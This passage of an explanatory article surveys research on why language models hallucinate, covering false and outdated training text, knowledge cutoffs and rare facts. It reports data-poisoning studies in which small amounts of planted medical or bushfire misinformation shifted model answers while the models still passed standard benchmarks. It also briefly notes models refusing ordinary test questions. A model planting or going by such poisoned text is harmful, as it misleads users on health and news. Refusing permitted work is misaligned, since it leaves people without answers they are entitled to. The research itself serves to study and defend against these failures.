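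The finding about coherent errors seems more likely to carry over. Krestnikov tested it on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, using a program to make a false copy of each by replacing names consistently, such as changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". After training on an even mix of true and false paragraphs, the models scored the true version higher in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth. A version with random replacements gave no interpretable result because there were too many possible false paragraphs to count.

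These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But in a model of any size that roughly copies the frequencies in its training text, five different misprints are less dangerous than one mistake copied five times, because each misprint appears only once. The disputed medical claims are closer to the copied mistake. Pages that say vaccines cause autism may give different reasons, but they all support the same false answer.

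### Style and source

Krestnikov gave right and wrong solutions the same style, so the models could not use style to tell them apart. On the web, true and false statements might differ in style. If encyclopedias usually give Merkel's birthplace as Hamburg and careless fan pages give Templin, a model can predict both kinds of page better by learning which town goes with which style. It would then be more likely to write Hamburg in an answer that sounds like an encyclopedia.

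Krestnikov cites two earlier studies on this. In *Formality is favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on conflicting statements followed the more formal and better-written text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) linked truthfulness to "personas", the kinds of writer that a model learns to imitate. Neither result means that a model has learned which sources are reliable. A model that favors formal text could also follow a planted article written in the style of a news agency.

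The wording of the prompt can also change how truthful the answers are. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and the share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%. A prompt that encouraged false ones lowered it to 12.5%. But most of the gain from the truthful prompt came from noncommittal answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

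To test whether a model trusts reliable sources more, researchers would have to attribute the same claim, in the same style and equally often, to a source that is usually right and to one that is usually wrong. If the model followed the first source on new questions, it would have learned something about reliability. For now, there is better evidence that developers can help by choosing the sources themselves, for example by giving Wikipedia extra weight. Gopher, one of the newer models that improved with size on TruthfulQA, was trained on text that DeepMind had filtered heavily in favour of high-quality and scientific sources.

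### False medical text

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether false medical text causes false answers. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. This was enough to make models more likely to spread medical errors, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. For vaccine misinformation, harmful content increased by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

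That amount of false text is one token in 100,000 of the whole corpus, but it can be a much larger share of the text about one treatment, as with planted pages on a narrow subject. The effect was modest. Most answers did not become false, and NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre, describes the effect as a greater risk of medical harm.

The altered models did as well as unaltered ones on common medical benchmarks, so ordinary tests did not reveal the damage. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content with a program that checked the models' output against a database of established medical relationships. The usefulness of such a filter also depends on how much harmless text it flags.

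### A false capital and the decisions based on it

False training text could harm more than a model's direct answers, because a model may use a fact without stating it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching control models on true ones. They used 1,000 false statements per country. In the two smallest models, for which the paper gives the full recipe, these made up about 35% of the training tokens. Hardly any real topic has one error repeated that much.

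When asked directly, the altered models ranked the false capital above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. At half the dose, the two smallest models saw 500 false statements and 465 true ones per country, and each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Their answers were thus split almost as evenly as the statements they saw, as with Krestnikov's single false rule, although these models had already learned the true capitals in their original training.

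Tian and Rizoiu then tested the models with a game in which eight cards show different cities. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick a card. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the altered models' answers than with the controls' answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led to that card in only 2.8% of games, against 1.1% for its control.

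The rule can correct one wrong answer per game, which hides some of the damage. But this is only part of the explanation, because even on single questions that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest altered model favoured the false capital only 42.4% of the time. One explanation is that the training taught these models a sentence more than a fact. They now continue "The capital of France is" with "Berlin", but they still rely partly on what they learned earlier when a question takes another form.

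The false statements also caused errors other than choosing the false capital. Gemma-2-9B picked the right card in 61.7% of games, compared with 88.1% for its control, and it chose the false capital in fewer than half of the extra mistakes. Some answers fitted the true capital and others fitted the false one, so the rule could select a third city.

Correcting models by training them on the true facts repaired their direct answers more reliably than their decisions in a game. In one experiment, where false statements had completely replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Control models that received the same correction won 88.4%. When the false statements had only been added to the true ones, as usually happens on the web, the corrected models still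 won 82.7%. The evidence for severe damage comes from only three runs of one small model, and in two other model families the correction also harmed the controls.

### A number and a story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action over the fires, but 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers put 100 passages based on the posts into a small model's training data, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens, and then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires.

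The false claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of the model's 36 answers. It appeared in three of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts, and in one after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 false answers included the original figure of 183. Others included 13 or 133 instead, so a fact-checker who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To test the effects of the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote passages that combined either number with either wording. When the passages described arrests for arson, the model repeated that claim in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% if they gave 183. When the passages mentioned charges instead, the model never stated that there were arson arrests, whichever number the passages gave. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the wording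 made a difference in all three training runs.

A model can repeat a falsehood of this kind in a form that none of the training pages contained. For example, the answer "13 people were arrested for arson" combines an imitative falsehood, the arson arrests, with an invented detail, the number. When the researchers supplied the right legal categories along with the question, none of the 12 answers asserted arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges.

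## How models come to repeat outdated facts

The 2020 page that names Angela Merkel as German chancellor was true when someone wrote it, unlike the Facebook posts about the bushfires, which were false from the start. The page is now out of date, so a crawler that saves it today adds an error to the next training corpus.

### Nine thousand pages against six hundred

Suppose a country replaces its finance minister after many years. The corpus contains 9,000 pages that name the old minister as the current one and 600 that name the new one. A model that copies these frequencies gives the old name a probability of 94% and the new name 6%. Because the 9,000 pages all give the same name, they act like a coherent error, although each was once correct.

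New text closes the gap slowly. If the 600 new pages appeared within six months, and nobody wrote another page naming the old minister, it would still take seven more years at that pace for as many pages to name the new minister as the old one.

A person who found both names would look at the dates. But most web text has no explicit link to a point in time, as Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) note in *Set the Clock*, and few of the pages that Pew sampled had a date. Dates can help a lot where they exist. Suppose 400 of the 9,600 pages mention a date after the change, and 360 of those name the new minister. A model that has learned this pattern gives the new name a probability of 90% when the question mentions such a date. When the question has no date, the probability is still about 6%, even though the model has learned the new name.

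### The announced cutoff and the effective one

Developers usually announce a single knowledge cutoff for a model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's knowledge of a particular source may match a much earlier date, which the paper calls the effective cutoff.

Researchers collected monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. They measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text and is based on the same penalty that developers use in training. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. For models trained on The Pile, the cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. For the RedPajama model, it was mid-2019, although the corpus includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

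One reason for this gap is that a new crawl contains a lot of old text. Common Crawl's 2023 scans, for example, include versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, often on other websites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's corpus were pre-2023 versions. The other is that software for removing duplicates missed many near-copies, including some that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore accumulated, while the 2023 version usually appeared once.

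The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times, which outweighed the older versions. Models trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model more outdated if it removes the extra copies of the newest text.

Perplexity shows which version of an article a model predicts best, but doesn't measure whether the model can answer questions about it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and looked for dates after which the scores dropped. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month each fact became public. They report the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level.

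| Model | Announced cutoff | Measured date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | drops in February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
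| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The announced dates look better for the newer models, but the two tests measure different things. The financial test dates the end of a decline in accuracy, which can start much earlier. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its measured date. For the older Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the cutoff for the training data as a whole. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may also know some things from up to a few months after its announced cutoff.

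Asking a model for its training cutoff is less reliable than reading the announced date. Grok-4's answer was a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, two years before the date Pęzik and colleagues measured.

### Leaders, coaches and provinces

A model's answer can be outdated because the fact changed after the training cutoff, or because the model gives an old answer that was already wrong by then. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Wolf, who was still governor at the cutoff. Asked who coaches the football club PSG in 2026, it named Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff.

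Most early tests did not separate outdated answers from other wrong ones. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) did, asking 24 models for 130 facts about the leaders of large countries, the clubs of famous athletes and the heads of big organisations. GPT-4 gave the current answer for 80% of them, an outdated one for 13% and something else for 7%. GPT-3, from 2020, was current on 42% and outdated on 47%. The scoring was lenient, because a model needed to be right on only one of three wordings of each question.

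Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 on questions whose answers had changed at least four times since 2000. Its answers best matched the facts of 2019, three years before its training cutoff. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022, but 55.9 against those for whichever year fitted best, so it often gave an answer that had once been right. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found the same pattern for recurring events such as the Winter Olympics. Small base models gave the latest answer for 4% of prompts, a real but older one for 81%, and an invented one for the rest.

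Models sometimes repeat an outdated fact even though they appear to have learned the newer one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that four small base models gave to the old and the new office-holder in 8,746 handovers, such as changes of prime minister, company chief or head coach. They kept the cases in which the new name had a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4.1% to 10.3% of these, the old name was more probable when the question had no date, and the new name was more probable when it did. The share was highest for heads of state, at up to 23.5%.

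*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) found a much larger gap between what current models can recall and what they answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. The paper tested 67 models by asking which province various old addresses belong to. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 models named the new province at least half the time. When it didn't, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 52% and GPT-6 Luna in 24%.

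This measure is strict. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 2%, but in 70% of its answers it gave the old province and then mentioned the change, which is enough to inform a reader. One could also reasonably object that someone who types an address with an abolished district may want the old province. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked about wards (the smallest units) by their new names, choosing names that had also existed before the reform. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the old address had largely determined their earlier replies. A DeepSeek model that knew about the reform still gave the old province for 82% of the wards.

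The number of older pages may explain this, as in the example of the minister, but neither Phan and Nguyen nor Hossain and colleagues counted pages in the training data.

Old answer keys can distort such tests. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in the benchmarks it examined had outdated answers by July 2025. A model with current knowledge loses points on these questions.

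### Training on newer text

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers can instead continue training an existing one on newer text. Pęzik and colleagues warn that this can damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It may also leave the model with weaker knowledge of the newer period. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored moderately lower on questions about the period after February 2023, and its scores collapsed for the period after December 2024. This pattern would fit a model that had received a limited amount of newer text after its main training. However, the model also declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the period between those dates, which lowered its score.

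A model can also learn about a change from newer text without changing its usual answer. Of the 13 Claude models that Phan and Nguyen tested, only the nine newest had learned about the Vietnamese reform. Only two of those nine, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, gave the new province alone in more than 10% of answers to the plain question.

Developers can give the newest version of a source extra weight, as The Pile did with Wikipedia. They could also label training pages with dates so that the model learns which facts belong to which period, but many pages don't state a date, and developers would first have to work it out.

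Zhao and colleagues tried to make a model use the latest facts it had already learned. They trained Llama 2 further on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, choosing questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly. Its score on other questions rose from 17.2 to 27.9. A prompt that stated the year and included a few examples did almost as well without any training, at 27.4, but with the training, users don't have to mention the year. Llama 2 was easier to steer to 2019 than to 2022, probably because its pretraining corpus contained more text about 2019 facts.

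### Editing stored facts

Another approach is to change individual facts in a trained model. Researchers had mostly tested editing methods on invented facts, so Mousavi and colleagues tested four methods on real ones. They used four older models and tried to correct the 41 to 60 outdated answers each had given. The scores combine success on the original questions and on reworded versions.

Two of the methods, ROME and MEMIT, alter the model's parameters. ROME scored at most 17% on any model. MEMIT reached 83% on GPT-J and 77% on Llama 2 Chat, but only 33% on GPT-2. Mistral Instruct no longer produced meaningful text after either kind of edit. SERAC, which keeps the new facts in a separate memory, never exceeded 36%. IKE puts the correct fact and some examples into the prompt. It scored above 90% on two models but 18% on Llama 2 Chat, and someone has to supply the correct fact for every question.

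These edits covered a few dozen facts per model, whereas the Vietnamese reform replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Mousavi and colleagues also did not test whether editing one fact changed related facts. A model edited to name the new minister might still name the old one when asked who presented this year's budget.

### Telling the model today's date

Many developers state the current date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In the Vietnamese test, this did little to help models that answered without first reasoning step by step. Ten of 12 such models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers.

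Putting the date in the question worked better than putting it in the system prompt. When the question began with "as of" and the month, all eight models that Phan and Nguyen compared in this way gave only the old province less often, though seven of them still did so in 10% to 86% of answers. When models reasoned first, the same wording eliminated these answers for seven of eight. The date may work better in the question because a dated question asks directly for that month's facts, while a model has to apply a date in the system prompt separately. Hossain and colleagues also found that a date in the question restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts they had identified.

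Models can repeat outdated facts even when they can look up the date. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool that returns the current date. When the models answered without reasoning, five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions and still gave the old province every time.

Dates can also cause new errors. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to place some wards in a neighbouring province, although the reform had not changed those wards' province. Their accuracy on such wards fell by 18 to 21 percentage points. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), some dates in the system prompt made Llama models refuse ordinary test questions or dispute the date. A date also cannot help a model recall a fact it never learned. Most models that did not know about the reform gave the same answers with or without a date.

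### Supplying current pages

Web search can provide facts from after the cutoff, if it finds the right page and the model bases its answer on it. To test whether models use the text they are given, Phan and Nguyen gave them passages directly. Seven small models that had not learned about the reform answered 71% to 98% of questions correctly with a current passage. When an old passage was added, 14% to 30% of their answers were outdated, and labelling the passages with their dates reduced this by at most four percentage points. Five models that had learned about the reform gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time. They may have done better because they had already learned the new facts, but they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

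The software must also detect when a search is needed, which is hard if the question does not look time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre needed intervention. Its answer used older, less protective American limits and gave no sign of uncertainty. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms per decilitre as its limit in February 2024, after the model's probable training cutoff.

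A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a fact is outdated, because the model may have seen thousands of pages that give the old answer. Elbadry and colleagues found that existing checks based on confidence or signs of correctness were near chance at detecting which facts had changed since the training cutoff, scoring 0.49 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) scored 0.80 to 0.93. In a simulation where a system could verify only a fifth of its answers, the classifier caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a standard measure of uncertainty. The study covered six models with cutoffs no later than June 2024. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outside users.

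## Why models err on rare facts even when the training text is correct

A model trained on text with no false or outdated statements could still invent a birthplace for the village councillor. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model whose probabilities fit its training text well must produce some falsehoods of this kind, even if the text contains none. In 2025 they and two colleagues at OpenAI extended the proof in the research paper behind the company's blog post. *Nature* published a version in April 2026 as "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". The new title shifts the emphasis from training to the tests that reward guessing.

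### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, in which a program sees a statement and decides whether it is valid. Any language model can do this task, because software can read off the probability that the model gives to the statement and accept the statement if the probability is high enough. If nobody could judge a certain kind of fact from the training text, a model will also write false statements of that kind, as long as its probabilities fit the text. The exact relation is:

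err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it writes is false.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible false ones.
- err_iiv is the share of wrong decisions in the judging task ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Half of the statements in this task come from the training text, which contains no errors in this proof, and half are random picks from the false ones. The program accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
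- δ (delta) measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. Accepted statements make up some share of what the model writes and some share of the training text, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

If a person's birthday is missing from the corpus, one date is valid and 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half of its decisions wrong. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The error rate must then be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

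The proof treats the program's two kinds of mistake separately. The program accepts a false statement only when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the program's.

The other mistake is to reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up 30% of the training text, then about 30% of the model's output, give or take δ, also consists of statements below the threshold. Nearly all of this output is false, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

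The relation also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model, a simple type of language model from the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half of such sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the model gets at least half of them wrong, even if its training text has no errors.

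### Why next-word training keeps δ small

Suppose accepted statements make up 60% of the training text but 70% of what the model writes, so δ is 0.1. Scaling down the probabilities of all these statements until they add up to 60% would lower the average penalty by about 0.02. Next-word training keeps making adjustments that lower the penalty, so a well-trained base model should end up with a δ near zero. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the average penalty under this kind of scaling, and the slope is zero when the penalty is at a minimum.

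OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 fits this argument. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, and post-training weakened the match. But Kalai and Vempala note that calibration on such an exam differs from calibration in free writing.

A small δ does not make a model accurate. If a model gave every plausible statement the same probability, its δ would be zero and almost everything it wrote would be false. Conversely, a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is close to 1 because that reply is rare in the training text.

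### Counting the facts that appear once

Getting an error rate from this relation requires estimating how often a model will encounter facts it had no chance to learn. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses singletons, the facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, with eight about each of 100 famous people and one about each of 200 other people. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of statements about people who appear only once, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, even though these people make up two thirds of those in the corpus. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was a singleton and that the other 999 don't mention the same person. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement someone writes has about a 20% chance of being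 about a person who isn't in the corpus.

If a base model makes birthday statements about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the statements will be about people missing from its training text. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, so about 20% of its birthday statements will be false. It could still memorise the birthdays of the 200 singletons and get them right. The number of singletons only indicates how many other people are missing.

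For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the formula subtracts about 0.005 for the wrong dates and about 0.015 for the sample size, leaving a minimum error rate of 0.18.

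| Training examples (N) | Subtracted for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the formula gives −0.71) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative result, which is uninformative because every error rate is at least zero. The result is negative because the singleton rate of a small sample is too uncertain for this proof, so it is not evidence that models trained on little text are more accurate.

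The lower bound on the error rate could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on the rest. With 100 million examples and a 20% singleton rate, its error rate is at most 20.1%. The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus.

These error rates are shares of all replies, including abstentions. The formula allows for training text that includes "I don't know", but a calibrated base model gives that reply only about as often as the text does. Always choosing the most probable answer doesn't help either, although it corrected for the scattered misprints in the councillor's birth year. If the model has no information about a birthday, its most probable date is right about one time in 365.

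The 2023 version of the bound also subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, but it leaves out prompts and "I don't know" replies. It measures calibration at all levels of confidence, whereas δ compares the model with its text at a single threshold. To hold with 99% confidence, the older bound must also subtract 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For birthdays, the later paper's example, that is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the older bound useless. It works better for facts with thousands or millions of possible false versions.

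### Lunches, citations and sums

Kalai and Vempala's main example is the statement that a woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular place last Tuesday. No rule predicts such a fact, and people seldom write it down twice. If half of these statements appeared only once in the training text, about half of the lunches a calibrated model described would be made up.

The bound does not apply to sums and inequalities, because a model can learn the rule behind them. It also largely does not apply to citations, because an article's title usually appears many times on the web, listed by its authors, their university and several indexes. There is thus no statistical reason for a model to invent articles, yet models have often done so. A court fined lawyers $5,000 after they submitted cases that a chatbot had made up. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause of these inventions,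 since a model's parameters must also store many other kinds of information. In that case, a database of known articles could help, even if developers built it only from the model's training text.

A larger corpus would not necessarily contain a smaller share of singletons. In many kinds of data, including word counts, the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. A bigger crawl finds more pages about Einstein, but also more obscure documents, such as village council minutes.

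### From Einstein to the village councillor

Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, while a village councillor's may appear on only one. Kalai's birthday is also a rare fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for it three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave dates in July, June and January, but the birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

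Real models need more repetition than models in the theory, which can answer perfectly about anyone they have seen once. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000.

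These counts overstate how often the model saw the answer. The researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question.

Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, and Kandpal and colleagues tested this in two ways. People who had the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so those questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on the full C4 corpus and one on a version without the documents that matched certain questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many matches, but hardly changed it on questions with few, because the original model could not answer those either. This is good evidence that repetition itself improves accuracy.

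Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. Extending the trend for BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, several thousand times as many as the largest BLOOM, to answer questions about rare facts well. Such a long extrapolation is weak evidence about models trained in other ways. Adding another web corpus would not help much either, because facts that were rare in one of the corpora they compared were mostly rare in the others.

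Newer and larger models are still less accurate on rare facts than on common ones, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which tests long answers, GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factuality on the most popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on the rarest. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B wrote less accurate biographies of people who are rarely mentioned.

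But a model can also write less about rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 subjects into three popularity groups by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, has about them. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the known facts about subjects in the least popular group and 39% in the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct changed much less, from 76% to 79%, while DeepSeek V3.2's share of correct statements rose from 51% to 63%. GPT-5.4 may have left out more of the facts it had low confidence in, which would be partial abstention.

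### Tests with controlled training text

Kandpal and colleagues used web text, which contains both errors and rare facts. To separate the effects of errors and rarity, Miao and Kearns trained models only on statements that were true in their data and varied how many of them appeared just once (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025).

Miao and Kearns began with very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. The training text was 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This confirms the direction of the effect, and the smaller rise in false records is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. The exact relation varied a good deal between models and data, so Miao and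 Kearns did not try to derive a general formula.

They then further trained four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. They also tested the prediction that making a model less calibrated can make it more truthful. For the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those examples, so it wrote about them more often and wrote less often about facts it had learned poorly. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, with no loss of accuracy when the researchers asked for particular facts.

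The effect was much smaller for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made it hallucinate more often, and repeating them early reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%. A model trained this way may also bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the published paper's reviewers have initials and affiliations that match Kalai and Vempala's, so the study is not a fully independent test of the theory.

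Rarity does not explain every error that models make when the training text is correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use facts that they know. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which of the two it was. The models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers wrong, depending on the model and its settings. Many of the errors remained even when the model had correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

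For example, given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model may choose Einstein over Enrico Fermi. Hu and colleagues also attribute such errors to frequency, because training text links Einstein with relativity so often that the association can outweigh the word "not". Here the error comes from a very common fact. Their mathematical argument is weaker than their test results because it assumes that the rest of the question does not change the model's preference between the two names, which makes it unsurprising that the model chooses the more familiar one.

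### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the "must" in their title, Kalai and Vempala caution against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their proof applies to calibrated models, and developers can give up some calibration in post-training. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They also argue in the blog post that hallucination is not inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain.

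Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in a different sense. According to *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), the formal debate began with a proof by Xu and colleagues. The proof uses the theory of what computers can compute to show that every language model gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data.

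This result has little bearing on how often errors occur. A model could be wrong on every question longer than a million words, of which there are infinitely many, and no user would notice. Suzuki (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proves that enough good training data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* accepts that this may work when the questions resemble the training data, but objects that the real world keeps producing new situations, in which a model has to generalise and is not guaranteed to be right. The finance minister who took office after the knowledge cutoff is a simple example.

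Abstaining avoids errors in both settings, but it also reduces the number of questions a model answers. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system can trivially avoid hallucinations by abstaining on every input. The important measure is how many questions a system can still answer correctly if it never hallucinates. For the birthdays, a model that recognised every unfamiliar person could abstain on the missing 20% and answer the other 80%. Real models recognise the limits of their knowledge less reliably, so they either make some errors or withhold some correct answers.

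### What clean text would and would not fix

Kalai and colleagues list false training text as another cause of errors, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". They consider its effect self-evident, so they give no formula for it, but they expect it to raise real error rates above their minimum. Kalai and Vempala likewise say that false and outdated text is "certainly" a factor in hallucination, but not the only one.

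As a rough illustration, suppose that 20% of questions concern people missing from the corpus, and that 3% of the corpus's statements about everyone else are false. A model that repeats false statements at the rate they appear in the corpus would get nearly all of the 20% wrong, plus 3% of the remaining 80%, for a total of about 22%. If developers removed every false statement, the error rate would fall only to about 20%. On questions about celebrities alone, the same model would be wrong 3% of the time, and removing the false statements would eliminate those errors.

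Whether noisy text is the main cause of errors therefore depends on what people ask. It is probably the main cause for disputed medical claims such as magnet therapy for arthritis, where many pages repeat the same falsehood. It is unlikely to be the main cause for obscure people's birthdays, because a model would have to guess most of them even if every page were correct. Nobody appears to have measured how many of a current chatbot's errors come from noisy text and how many from the rarity of facts. The singleton rate alone could not settle this, because the formula assumes that users ask about each person as often, proportionally, as the training text mentions them. Someone who mostly asks about neighbours and local officials will see more errors than the formula suggests.

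The proof treats each fact as independent of all others, but many real facts are connected, like a person's age and year of birth. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such connections could bring the error rate below their minimum.

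## How later training makes a model guess or decline

Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rates apply to base models, which continue a prompt the way their training text would. Post-training changes which replies a model tends to give, so it can bring the error rate below that minimum. This is easiest when the corpus contains both the right answer and the wrong one.

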